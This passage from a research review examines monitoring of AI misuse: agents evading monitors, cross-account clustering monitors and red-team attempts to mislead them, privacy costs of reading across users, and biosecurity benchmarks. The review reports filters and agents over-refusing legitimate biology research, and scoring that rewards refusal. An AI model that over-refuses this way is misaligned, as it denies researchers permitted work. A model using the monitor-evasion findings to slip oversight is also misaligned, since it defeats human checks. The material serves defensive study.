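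These figures also come from fixed runs, in which nobody was trying to evade the monitor being tested. Pramod and colleagues had a model reword stored runs to avoid detection, and it succeeded in at most 5 of 40 cases. But the model could not change the agent's actions, as a real attacker could. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitors, in which the agent itself is the attacker. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, with a false positive rate of 1%, missed 20 of those attacks in all ten attempts.

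## Can harm split across sessions and accounts be pieced together?

The monitors in the last two sections could read the run that contained the harm. They would be much less useful if someone spread the work over several runs, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, or over several accounts.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a test attack that spread a task over separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught it about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks. They then built a monitor that looks for related activity across accounts while the agents are still working.

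### Grouping similar requests

As in a standard monitor, a language model first reads each new request along with the conversation so far and gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

A second model turns the same text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together, so accounts working on parts of one project may end up near each other, even if none of their requests looks harmful.

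The monitor then assigns the request to a cluster, which is a group of similar earlier requests. Each cluster has a centroid, roughly the average of its members' vectors. If e is the new request's vector and cⱼ is the centroid of cluster j, the monitor picks the cluster with the highest similarity:

j* = arg max ⟨e, cⱼ⟩

The angle brackets mean that the monitor multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Suppose a request has similarities of 0.35, 0.62 and 0.81 to three clusters. With a threshold of 0.7, it joins the third cluster and slightly shifts that cluster's centroid, but with a threshold of 0.85, it starts a fourth cluster.

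Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. The list works like the single-account buffer described earlier, except that its entries can come from people with no connection to each other.

Most requests never reach the language model that judges the combined evidence. The monitor calls it only when the new request looks suspicious by itself, though not suspicious enough for an immediate refusal, or when the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious entries. The second condition is met when the sum of the cluster's k highest scores passes a threshold and k earlier entries score above a minimum.

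For example, let k be 3, the minimum 0.3 and the threshold for the total 1.2. A cluster with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 doesn't qualify. If another account then adds a request that scores 0.45, the top three scores add up to 1.35. The language model then reviews the cluster, even though none of the four requests would have attracted attention alone.

The language model reads the new request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it. The researchers instructed the model to give more weight to evidence that recurs in different sessions than to evidence repeated within one session.

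Clustering makes this practical by reducing the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among N past conversations takes about N²/2 comparisons, and comparing one new request with all of them takes N. The monitor compares the request only with the M cluster centroids. If 100,000 conversations formed 1,000 clusters, these three methods would take about five billion, 100,000 and 1,000 comparisons, respectively.

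### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers mixed conversations from their attack into recordings of coding agents and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and they counted a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
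|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Both monitors used the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, so the improvement comes from combining evidence, not from a better model. The improvement is modest, since at 100 to one the new monitor still missed about a third of the attacks.

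False alarms are also substantial. In the researchers' example of 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusals in about 400 of the harmless conversations. The share of harmful traffic on real services is probably far below 1%, and the researchers report that the monitor's advantage narrows as the number of harmless conversations grows very large.

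The new monitor also caught attacks sooner. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it took 25.4 harmful steps to detect an attack when set to catch 85% of them, while an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% took 37.2. The paper's claim of about 30% earlier detection is based on these figures. But the researchers counted a missed attack at its full length, so part of the gain comes from missing fewer attacks. The new monitor's false positive rate at this setting was 4.3%, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary monitor when set to catch the same share of attacks.

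About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor. Almost all of the added delay was in the few requests sent to the language model for review.

The test provides less evidence about people whose honest work resembles an attack. The researchers treated hacking competition exercises as forbidden, which gave them realistic tasks to detect, but they don't argue that real services should refuse them. The harmless traffic was mainly ordinary software and web work. Security testers would be more likely than these ordinary users to share a cluster with attackers, and the researchers acknowledge in their instructions to the judge that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

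### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally couldn't. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

In the exercise, the monitor sometimes missed links because related requests landed in neighbouring clusters and no single cluster collected enough evidence for a review. The researchers then let the monitor check a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The false alarms came from ambiguous entries that stayed in a cluster's memory too long, so the researchers changed how the monitor removes duplicates and ranks the remaining entries.

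They also found that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within one conversation the rate stopped rising after roughly 8,000 tokens. The pattern held for ordinary jailbreaks too, because people who keep trying tend to reuse variants of the same attempt, even under a new username.

Attackers can target a monitor that reads text from many accounts. Azarafrooz points out that harmless-looking sessions can combine into an instruction aimed at the monitor. In the red-teaming exercise, the monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which people tried to mislead the judge, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. The paper gives no comparable rate for attacks spread over several accounts, which the monitor was designed to catch.

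### When innocent groups look coordinated

Similar requests from several accounts can have innocent explanations. Students work on the same assignment, and companies run the same script from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines how much this limits detection. It covers a different harm, in which groups use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them, but the defender must also connect the accounts. Khilar assumes that payment details and other identifying clues have failed to link them, which leaves only the queries.

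A campaign is then visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group in the same period. Suppose that an innocent group whose queries look just like the campaign's appears in a fraction π of weeks. The monitor can't tell the two apart, so it flags the innocent group as often as it would flag the campaign. Its false positive rate α is therefore at least π times its recall, which gives

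recall ≤ α / π.

If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. The provider can raise that limit by using different evidence, but not by using a better model.

If the campaign does differ slightly from innocent traffic, a provider can wait for the evidence to build up. The best possible test needs about ln(1/α) / D weeks, where D is the average evidence from one week, measured as the log of the likelihood ratio in the earlier Bayes calculation. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. That may be soon enough to stop someone from copying a model, but much too late for a break-in that takes a day.

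Khilar tested these ideas on real chat logs, treating each internet address as an account. On weeks of data not used in the design, the monitor caught straightforward campaigns 86–100% of the time, with a false positive rate of about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that assessed each account separately caught almost none.

However, the 50 accounts in each campaign made up 14–50% of all monitored accounts. When their share was 2.5% or less, no monitor combined good recall with an acceptable number of false alarms. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 accounts would be only 0.05%. Harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics test on the model from a few accounts, as research teams that evaluate AI models do, also set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as real campaigns did.

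Results were better when the provider already knew some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96–100% of the total, but the thresholds were chosen after the fact and the campaign's size was known. Clustering may be more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. In its reseller case, Anthropic also started from known accounts, linking the operator's logins to accounts it had already banned.

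### Work that one provider never receives

Clustering can only connect requests that reach the same provider, so it can't reassemble a project that someone has divided between companies.

Companies can share what they find with each other. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to AI models, dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security vulnerabilities, and that this helped them improve their defences.

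The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six participants in an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers only specific kinds of information and uses, partly to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage.

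This kind of exchange works best once one company has recognised a threat and can pass on a name, a method or a technical clue. It doesn't pool ordinary customer conversations, so it probably wouldn't reveal a project whose pieces look harmless to every company involved. Pooling those conversations would address that problem but give customers many more reasons to worry about privacy.

Models with downloadable weights leave a larger gap because people can run them on their own computers, where no AI company receives the traffic. If one of these models does the openly harmful parts of the work and a stronger model does the rest, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the stronger model's provider has only harmless requests to cluster.

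Honest customers also have a reason to choose open models. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies are turning to them because they want guaranteed control over their data. If providers respond to distributed attacks by keeping more data, they may drive some legitimate work to places where nobody monitors it.

Cloud companies could do some of the monitoring when a downloadable model runs on rented computers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses automated checks that would keep logs only after a precise detector had found signs of a particular kind of misuse. This would limit the intrusion, but harmless-looking pieces would not set off the detector, so the cloud company would not keep them. Another option is to look for unusual patterns of computing use, but according to the paper, misuse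 probably wouldn't stand out enough. Some people have also objected that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. None of these measures would cover a model running on someone's own machine.

### Data that a provider does not keep

Even a single provider can't connect requests it has already deleted. Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety checks for these customers judged each interaction separately.

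Anthropic first responded to this problem by requiring data retention. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from 9 June 2026 organisations with zero retention had to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days to use its most capable models. Anthropic argued that espionage and data-extortion campaigns may be detectable only when a classifier can examine many requests together. Staff can't read the conversations by default, and the system logs all access.

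In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called the rule essential but a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. The same month, OpenAI announced a different approach called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic designed an alternative to its own rule with more than 100 customers and introduced it on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

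| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | With Anthropic or the cloud platform that supplies the model | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |
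| Who can read flagged content | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff; no Anthropic review required | The customer's staff, who can choose to share it with OpenAI |

In the two newer systems, software can still look for patterns across a customer's sessions without the AI company's employees needing to read them. Banks and hospitals often have staff who are already cleared to see confidential material, so those staff may also be better placed to recognise a false alarm.

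An alert to the customer is useful if a criminal has stolen a password or an employee is misusing an account. If the whole organisation is involved in the harm, it only warns the people responsible. OpenAI receives a limited signal that it can use to decide on enforcement. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what it would learn in such a case.

Neither announcement states whether the system can compare activity across customers. That comparison is the main purpose of the monitor by Brown and colleagues, and it is harder when each customer holds its own data. A system that works only within each account could catch a long attack from one organisation but miss an attack spread across ten.

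Data retention limits create another gap. Some of the campaigns that Cisco Talos found ran for several months, while Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days. It can keep flagged material for longer, but an early step that looked harmless would be gone by the time a later step made its purpose clear.

These systems are still new, and there are no published figures for how much misuse either one catches. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on 25 November that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had reached public beta. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists open problems, including how customers can appeal and whom they have to trust when the software changes.

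### The objection to reading across users

Individual users usually have less protection than these businesses. Zero retention has never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Individuals also discuss illnesses, legal problems and unpublished work with AI systems, and most have done nothing to warrant an investigation.

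Unlike monitoring one account, monitoring across accounts requires the provider to compare these users' conversations with those of strangers, so one person's request can receive extra scrutiny because of what other people have written. If a toxicologist's question falls into a cluster with several suspicious ones, the judge will read them together and may refuse the toxicologist's question. The toxicologist can't see the other entries and so can't explain why the resemblance is innocent. A tool that finds coordinated criminals could also find political organisers or journalists' sources, depending on who controls it and what they search for.

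Anthropic has mainly responded to the privacy concern by showing analysts groups of conversations instead of individual ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and writes a title and description for each group. Without reading anyone's CV, an analyst might see that many people are asking for help with job applications.

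Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of each conversation summary, and the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. The model leaves out private details again when it describes a group, and another model then removes any group whose description still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final groups. On about 19,500 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

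This method can reveal coordinated misuse. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators concluded the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also helped them find people reselling access to Claude. A simple search for repeated text would have missed some of these cases because the wording varied.

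But the privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement. Tamkin and colleagues say that safety investigations don't use the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and that authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The reassurance that analysts see only broad patterns therefore applies to Clio's research use, not to its use in enforcement. Anthropic limits who can see the enforcement results and doesn't punish anyone automatically on the basis of a group. These restrictions are useful, but they require users to trust the company's internal rules.

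Clio also has limited value against a small, careful group. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so its creators say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It excludes customers with zero-retention agreements. Because it analyses stored conversations in batches, it is better suited to discovering a campaign than to stopping its next step.

Later research has challenged Clio's privacy protections even in ordinary use. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. The researchers, knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, planted conversations that made the system's summaries reveal the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The final privacy check often failed to detect the leak. They did not attack Anthropic's live system, and an outsider would need access to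 the summaries to learn anything from them.

That access is becoming more common. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves, and Anthropic published the resulting summaries. Imperial College London audited the released data and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider someone who plants large numbers of conversations in advance, and argue that only a mathematical guarantee would be enough.

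The best-known guarantee of this kind is differential privacy. Under it, replacing one person's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions, but other researchers have since built a chat-summarising system with formal guarantees.

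Differential privacy creates a more basic problem for enforcement. Suppose that a tool outputs a list of accounts to investigate, ε is 1, and an account with a harmless history has a 1% chance of being listed. If its owner had used it for something harmful, that chance could be at most about 2.7%, because the guarantee limits the increase to a factor of e^ε. The list would be almost useless to an investigator. The limit is much looser for a group, because replacing the data of k people can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to e^(kε). The tool could therefore reveal that a large campaign exists, but investigators would need other evidence, or access without the guarantee, to identify the accounts involved.

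## Can dangerous research be told apart from legitimate research?

Even if a provider overcame the obstacles in the last section and could read every step of a scientist's project, from the first literature search to the draft paper, it might not be able to tell whether the project was dangerous. When someone splits a phishing attack into harmless-looking requests, a monitor can usually recognize the attack once it puts the requests back together. But a research project can be ambiguous even when the monitor sees all of it, because honest scientists may take the same steps in the same order as malicious ones.

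### What dangerous and legitimate projects share

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives several examples of overlap between dangerous and legitimate research. Methods for making vaccines can also produce harmful viruses. Mapping how a pathogen evolves can help health authorities prepare, but it can also reveal gaps in people's immunity. Scientists can also study dangerous toxins with tools meant for creating treatments. Antivenom research has the same problem, since scientists have to understand how a toxin works to neutralise it.

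This overlap weakens the main advantage of a long history. If most steps of a vaccine project are about as likely in a weapons project, even a hundred of them may barely change the odds of harm in the Bayes calculation. The monitor has to find the few steps that differ, if any do.

Sometimes dangerous and legitimate research differ only in purpose. Two laboratories could run the same experiment, one to protect people from a disease and the other to spread it, and neither would have to tell the agent why. The scientists may not know either, like most of those who worked for Biopreparat. A monitor can look for indirect evidence of the purpose, such as the military institute in the chikungunya case, but that is only evidence about who is doing the research.

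In other projects, the danger comes from combining methods that are each routine. A monitor that reads the whole run is more likely to detect the danger in these projects than in others, because the run contains all the methods.

The difference between dangerous and legitimate research can also lie in the data. A request to analyse an attached genetic sequence reads the same whether the sequence comes from a harmless organism or a disguised dangerous one. To notice the danger, a monitor would have to interpret the sequence as a biologist would, and reading more of the conversation might not help.

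Nobody has agreed on where to draw the line between dangerous and legitimate research, either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, concludes that AI developers and policymakers have not set clear and consistently applied boundaries for the most dangerous capabilities. Anyone who tests a monitor therefore has to decide what counts as dangerous, and that choice can affect the result as much as the monitor does.

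### Hazards hidden in the data

BioSecBench-Refusal, a July 2026 benchmark, compares how AI agents respond to legitimate biology tasks and to dangerous ones that resemble them. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 experts wrote the 107 tasks. They adapted 61 from published research and invented the other 46, which look like real research but conceal a hazard, typically in the attached data.

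The researchers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a language model with the software that lets it work as an agent. They ran each configuration three times on every task, for a total of 5,136 runs. The configurations refused 7–74% of the legitimate tasks and 1–62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused legitimate tasks more often. The gap grew with the task's biosafety level (how strictly a laboratory must contain an organism), at least up to level 3 of 4.

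Configurations that refused a larger share of the hazardous tasks also tended to refuse a larger share of the legitimate ones (correlation 0.91). LatchBio takes this as a sign that the surface wording of the request causes both kinds of refusal. The legitimate tasks contained many words that could set off a filter, such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The experts had kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, but these still contained technical terms that a filter might associate with dual-use work.

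The correlation alone is weak evidence for this explanation. Suppose one company's filter refuses 5% of legitimate tasks and 60% of hazardous ones, and a stricter company's filter refuses 20% and 90%. The two rates rise together even though both filters separate the tasks well. Comparing the two rates within each configuration gives stronger evidence. A filter that recognised the hazards would refuse hazardous tasks more often than legitimate ones, however strict it was, and nearly all of these configurations did the opposite.

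The experts also contributed to this reversal by removing warning words from the hazardous tasks and leaving them in the legitimate ones, so any filter that relied on those words was bound to do badly. This is a fair test against a careful adversary, who would also avoid such words. The reversal may not hold for all dangerous requests, because many are probably less well disguised.

Some of the refusals of legitimate tasks may also have been reasonable. The experts took these tasks from published research, but publication doesn't prove that a company should let an anonymous user's agent repeat the work. For some of the tasks, a company might prefer to check who the user is first.

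### Does reasoning help?

In most configurations, more than half of the refusals came from a filter that the AI company applies before the agent can reason about the task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 itself refused 4% of the legitimate tasks, and the company's filter blocked another 40%.

The researchers therefore also asked the agents to judge whether each task should be accepted or refused on biosecurity grounds, instead of doing it. This gave the agents a reason to look for hidden hazards in the material. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok refused 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13% when asked to do the work, an increase of at most three of the 46 tasks. LatchBio calls the result preliminary because the filters blocked so many tasks that the agents had few decisions left to make.

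In one configuration, the change also raised GPT-5.5's own refusals of legitimate tasks from about 4% to 20%, while the company's filter still blocked 40%. The agent had become more likely to refuse, but there is little sign that it had become better at telling dangerous tasks from legitimate ones.

A later experiment, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (August 2026), fits this pattern. It tested six downloadable safety classifiers on 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the legitimate ones. This time the researchers put the attached data, which contained the evidence, directly into the text that the classifiers read.

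Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most hazards, 25 of 33 (76%), but also refused 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks (55%). With so few tasks, the difference between these rates could be due to chance. Mistral's Shieldstral gave legitimate tasks higher danger scores than hazards on average, and its AUC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The reasons the classifiers gave were often wrong. One classifier labelled a malaria-control project as sexual content. Llama Guard 4 cited its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times on legitimate research and three times on the hazardous tasks. It mostly caught the hazardous tasks by labelling them as misuse of computer code, probably because they came with scripts or data files. Most of the classifiers refused a diagnostic test for Ebola, which suggests that the name of a disease was enough to trigger a refusal.

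Another of the six, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, writes out its reasoning. On hazardous tasks, the median length of that reasoning was 343 words when it correctly flagged the task and 141 when it missed the hazard. On legitimate tasks, the median was 321 words for mistaken refusals and 202 for correct approvals. LatchBio suggests that the model needs to reason at length to find a hidden threat, but that doing so can also lead it to a wrong answer. A simpler description is that the classifier tended to write more when it refused. Dhodapkar and Pishori saw something similar when they gave a judge more context and it flagged more runs, both hazardous and legitimate.

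These classifiers are small, and most were built for general safety rather than biology. An AI company's complete system has other layers, and newer models may be better at reasoning about sequences. But *BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, still found that refusal rates differed sharply between providers in 7,326 runs with more recent models.

LatchBio, which sells biology software, has a stake in these results. Its customers benefit if AI companies refuse legitimate research less often, and one of its partners on the benchmark described using frontier AI for bioengineering as a daily frustration. Its Latch Biosecurity business also sells safety audits and checks on whether customers are legitimate, so the company could gain from evidence that existing safeguards fail. The measurements may still be right, but someone without a stake should repeat them.

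Each BioSecBench-Refusal task supplies all its evidence in a single job. The benchmark therefore tests whether a safeguard can find a hazard in the material it is given, not whether it can connect the parts of a project spread over many sessions. A monitor with a perfect memory would still fail these tasks if it could not understand the data.

### When the danger is in the question

AI models do much better when the wording of a request reveals the danger. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 542 direct questions written by 15 biologists and other specialists. They sorted the questions into three groups:

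| Group | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

For general users, a model should refuse questions in the first two groups and answer those in the third. The four strictest models, all from Anthropic, refused 94–96% of the first two groups and answered 76–89% of the third. That is a clear separation, and very different from the results on BioSecBench-Refusal. The harmless questions these models refused were mostly about subjects close to the boundary, such as virology and biosafety.

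A model can also refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. Within weeks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous questions to refusing 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by at most about two percentage points. SecureBio attributes the change to new filters outside the model. Still, even the four strictest models consistently missed some dangers. One subject, which the researchers keep confidential, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous questions these models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every question about it.

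BioTIER doesn't resolve the dual-use problem, though. For the middle group, the right answer depends on who is asking, which a model can't tell from the question. Refusing a virologist who asked one of those 149 questions for a legitimate project would count as correct. The harmless questions also tended to be shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a model could have told some of them apart by style.

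*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences in style. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests, and within each set only the target protein changes. The first request targets a human protein, the second a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. It also includes 15 openly harmful requests as a check.

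Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the openly harmful requests, but refusal rates on the main set ranged from below 1% to about 95%. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, the project's online results table, lists nine models that reliably refuse openly harmful requests. These models refused between 3% and 91% of the requests about ordinary human proteins. Refusal of openly harmful requests is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will treat a working biologist.

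Weidener and colleagues score a model by subtracting its refusal rate for human proteins from its refusal rate for the most dangerous targets. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of a maximum of 1. But the researchers describe even the requests about dangerous targets as legitimate research. The score therefore measures how consistently a model refuses research on certain targets and doesn't measure how well it recognises harmful research on them.

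Antivenoms work by binding to toxins, so a request to design a protein that binds to a toxin may be a request for an antidote. A model could get a near-perfect score by refusing all such requests.

### Checking each stage of a research agent

Unlike the tests above, *SciTrace* (June 2026) follows a project from one step to the next. It adds two safeguards to SafeScientist, an earlier research agent that takes a user's request, discusses ideas, uses scientific tools and writes a paper.

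*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses four monitors to watch AI agents as they do research. One screens the user's request, another follows the agents' discussion, a third checks how they use scientific tools, and the last reviews the paper they write for ethical problems. The researchers also built SciSafetyBench, which has 240 research tasks in six fields and 120 tasks that involve hazardous use of simulated laboratory tools. AI models proposed the tasks, and human experts checked that the facts were right and the risks genuine.

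In a quarter of the 240 research tasks, the user openly wants something malicious, and in another quarter the user conceals a harmful aim. The rest are tasks that could go wrong without any bad intention, or neutral tasks that are hazardous to carry out. Hospitals and laboratories do work of the last kind every day under safety rules, so a system that refuses nearly all the tasks would refuse a good deal of legitimate work.

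The scoring nevertheless rewards refusal. In the main comparison, an AI model gave each result a safety score of up to 5, and any task that the system refused received a 5 automatically. On 20 biology tasks, SafeScientist averaged 3.30 without a filter on requests, when it refused nothing, and 4.83 with the filter, when it refused 18. The refusals contributed 90 of the roughly 96.6 points, so the two tasks it accepted averaged about 3.3, and the filter's entire improvement came from refusing. The researchers also left refused tasks out of the quality scores, so their conclusion that the research was just as good with the filter rests on two papers.

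*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified a different weakness in SafeScientist, whose monitors don't share what they find. A concern about the original idea may therefore be lost by the time the agent starts using tools.

Their first safeguard is a risk record kept for the whole project. At each stage, a language model reads the current work and the record, then adds a rating from "safe" to "block". The overall rating is the highest so far, and it rises further if certain risks occur together, such as dual-use biology and the production of hazardous material.

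The second safeguard checks every tool call against the complete history before the call runs. It calculates a score

s = 0.4h + 0.4c + r.

Here h is 1 if the research request is harmful in itself and 0 if it isn't. The value of c is 1 if the new call and the earlier ones form a dangerous sequence, and 0 otherwise. The last term, r, is 0 if the call is safe by itself, 0.1 if that is uncertain and 0.2 if it is unsafe. The system allows a call that scores below 0.4, blocks one that scores above 0.5, and changes anything in between into a safer alternative.

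If the request is harmless and the latest call is safe but the sequence is dangerous, the score is 0.4, so the system changes the call but doesn't block it. It blocks a call in a dangerous sequence only if the request is also harmful or the call is unsafe by itself. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but it also means that the system never blocks a call when only the sequence reveals the harm.

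### What SciTrace caught

To test the second safeguard, Swaminathan and colleagues found 80 sequences that SafeScientist had approved one call at a time but that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged unsafe as a whole. SciTrace blocked or changed at least one call in 63 of them, or 78.8%.

| Field | Dangerous sequences | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 18 | 15 |
| Chemistry | 16 | 13 |
| Information science | 14 | 9 |
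| Medicine | 12 | 10 |
| Materials science | 11 | 9 |
| Physics | 9 | 7 |

Most of the benefit came from checking each call against the history. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the model, 78.1% of SafeScientist's tool calls were safe without either safeguard. The risk record alone raised this to 79.2%, the history check alone to 89.7%, and both together to 92.5%. The two safeguards added 37–44% to the running time, or 21 to 63 seconds per project, which would matter little in research that takes hours.

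This is useful evidence that a history can reveal risks that a call-by-call check misses, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two systems. The researchers chose the 80 sequences because SafeScientist had missed them, so its score on them was bound to be zero. The sequences were also short, averaging 3.5 tool calls and never exceeding seven. On the other hand, all four models in the study date from 2024, and today's models would probably recognise more of the dangerous sequences.

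It is also unclear how many of the 80 were really dangerous, because GPT-4o assigned the labels. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its safety scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry and 0.62 in physics and materials science. That is reasonable agreement on average, but GPT-4o could still have mislabeled many individual projects.

In the paper's main biology example, an agent is studying antibiotic resistance to design a treatment. It looks up a pathogen's genes, compares them with known resistance genes and asks for a prediction of a protein's structure. SciTrace rates the request as not inherently harmful and each call as routine, but it classifies the sequence of calls as dangerous. It then tells the agent to use a harmless organism for the last step.

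The study counts this as a success, but many biologists would probably call it a false alarm. Drug developers follow the same sequence, and a prediction based on a different organism may not answer their question. If other sequences among the 63 are similar, some of the study's reported recall is interference with legitimate research.

Other examples are more persuasive, but not all of them depend on the sequence. In a chemistry case, one call contained the structure of a compound that the paper identifies as a controlled chemical weapons precursor, so checking that call against a list of banned substances might have been enough. In a medical case, a high dose combined with infrequent monitoring would have put patients in a drug trial at risk. SciTrace made the trial safer instead of stopping it, which is probably what a careful colleague would have done.

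The study also can't show how often SciTrace would disrupt ordinary research, because all the tasks are high-risk and neither the main results nor the appendices give a false positive rate for ordinary projects. A monitor that flagged every tool call would have caught all 80 dangerous sequences. Swaminathan and colleagues found that the agent chose nearly the same mix of tools as before and outright refusals rose by only 5.9 percentage points, so SciTrace wasn't simply refusing everything, but those figures also come from high-risk tasks.

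SafeScientist's test of laboratory tools comes a little closer to measuring the effect on honest users. When the instructions were benign, adding the tool monitor raised the share of safe calls from 43.3% to 50.0%, and the share that human reviewers considered both safe and correct from 70.6% to 75.0%. This suggests that the monitor didn't hinder benign work much. However, Zhu and colleagues chose these tasks for their hazards too, and they don't report how often the monitor flagged a call that was already safe.

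### The test that is missing

BioSecBench-Refusal includes legitimate research, but it tests safeguards on single jobs, and most of its refusals happened before the agent had done anything. SciTrace checks a project's history but includes no ordinary research. Together they show that wording easily misleads filters and that a project's history can provide additional warnings. They don't show that a monitor with access to that history can tell a dangerous project from a legitimate one that uses the same methods.

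No published study has run the test needed to answer this question. Researchers would need complete records of real, long, legitimate projects, including work on pathogens and toxins, and of projects that independent experts had judged dangerous from equally complete records. They would then have to report both recall and the false positive rate per project.

One obstacle is that few suitable records are public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research, mainly in computing, and found that the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38% of them. AI companies have many more records, but these contain their customers' unpublished work. Ding and colleagues also argue that safety results for a model alone are not valid evidence about the research system built on it, so combining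 results from question-and-answer tests wouldn't be a substitute for records of runs.

Dangerous examples are even harder to obtain. Real cases are rare, and publishing a convincing one could help someone repeat it. BioTIER restricts its questions to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, and Weidener and colleagues keep their 15 harmful requests private. Experts may also disagree about a project even with the full record. Anthropic investigated its five biological cases in detail and still did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

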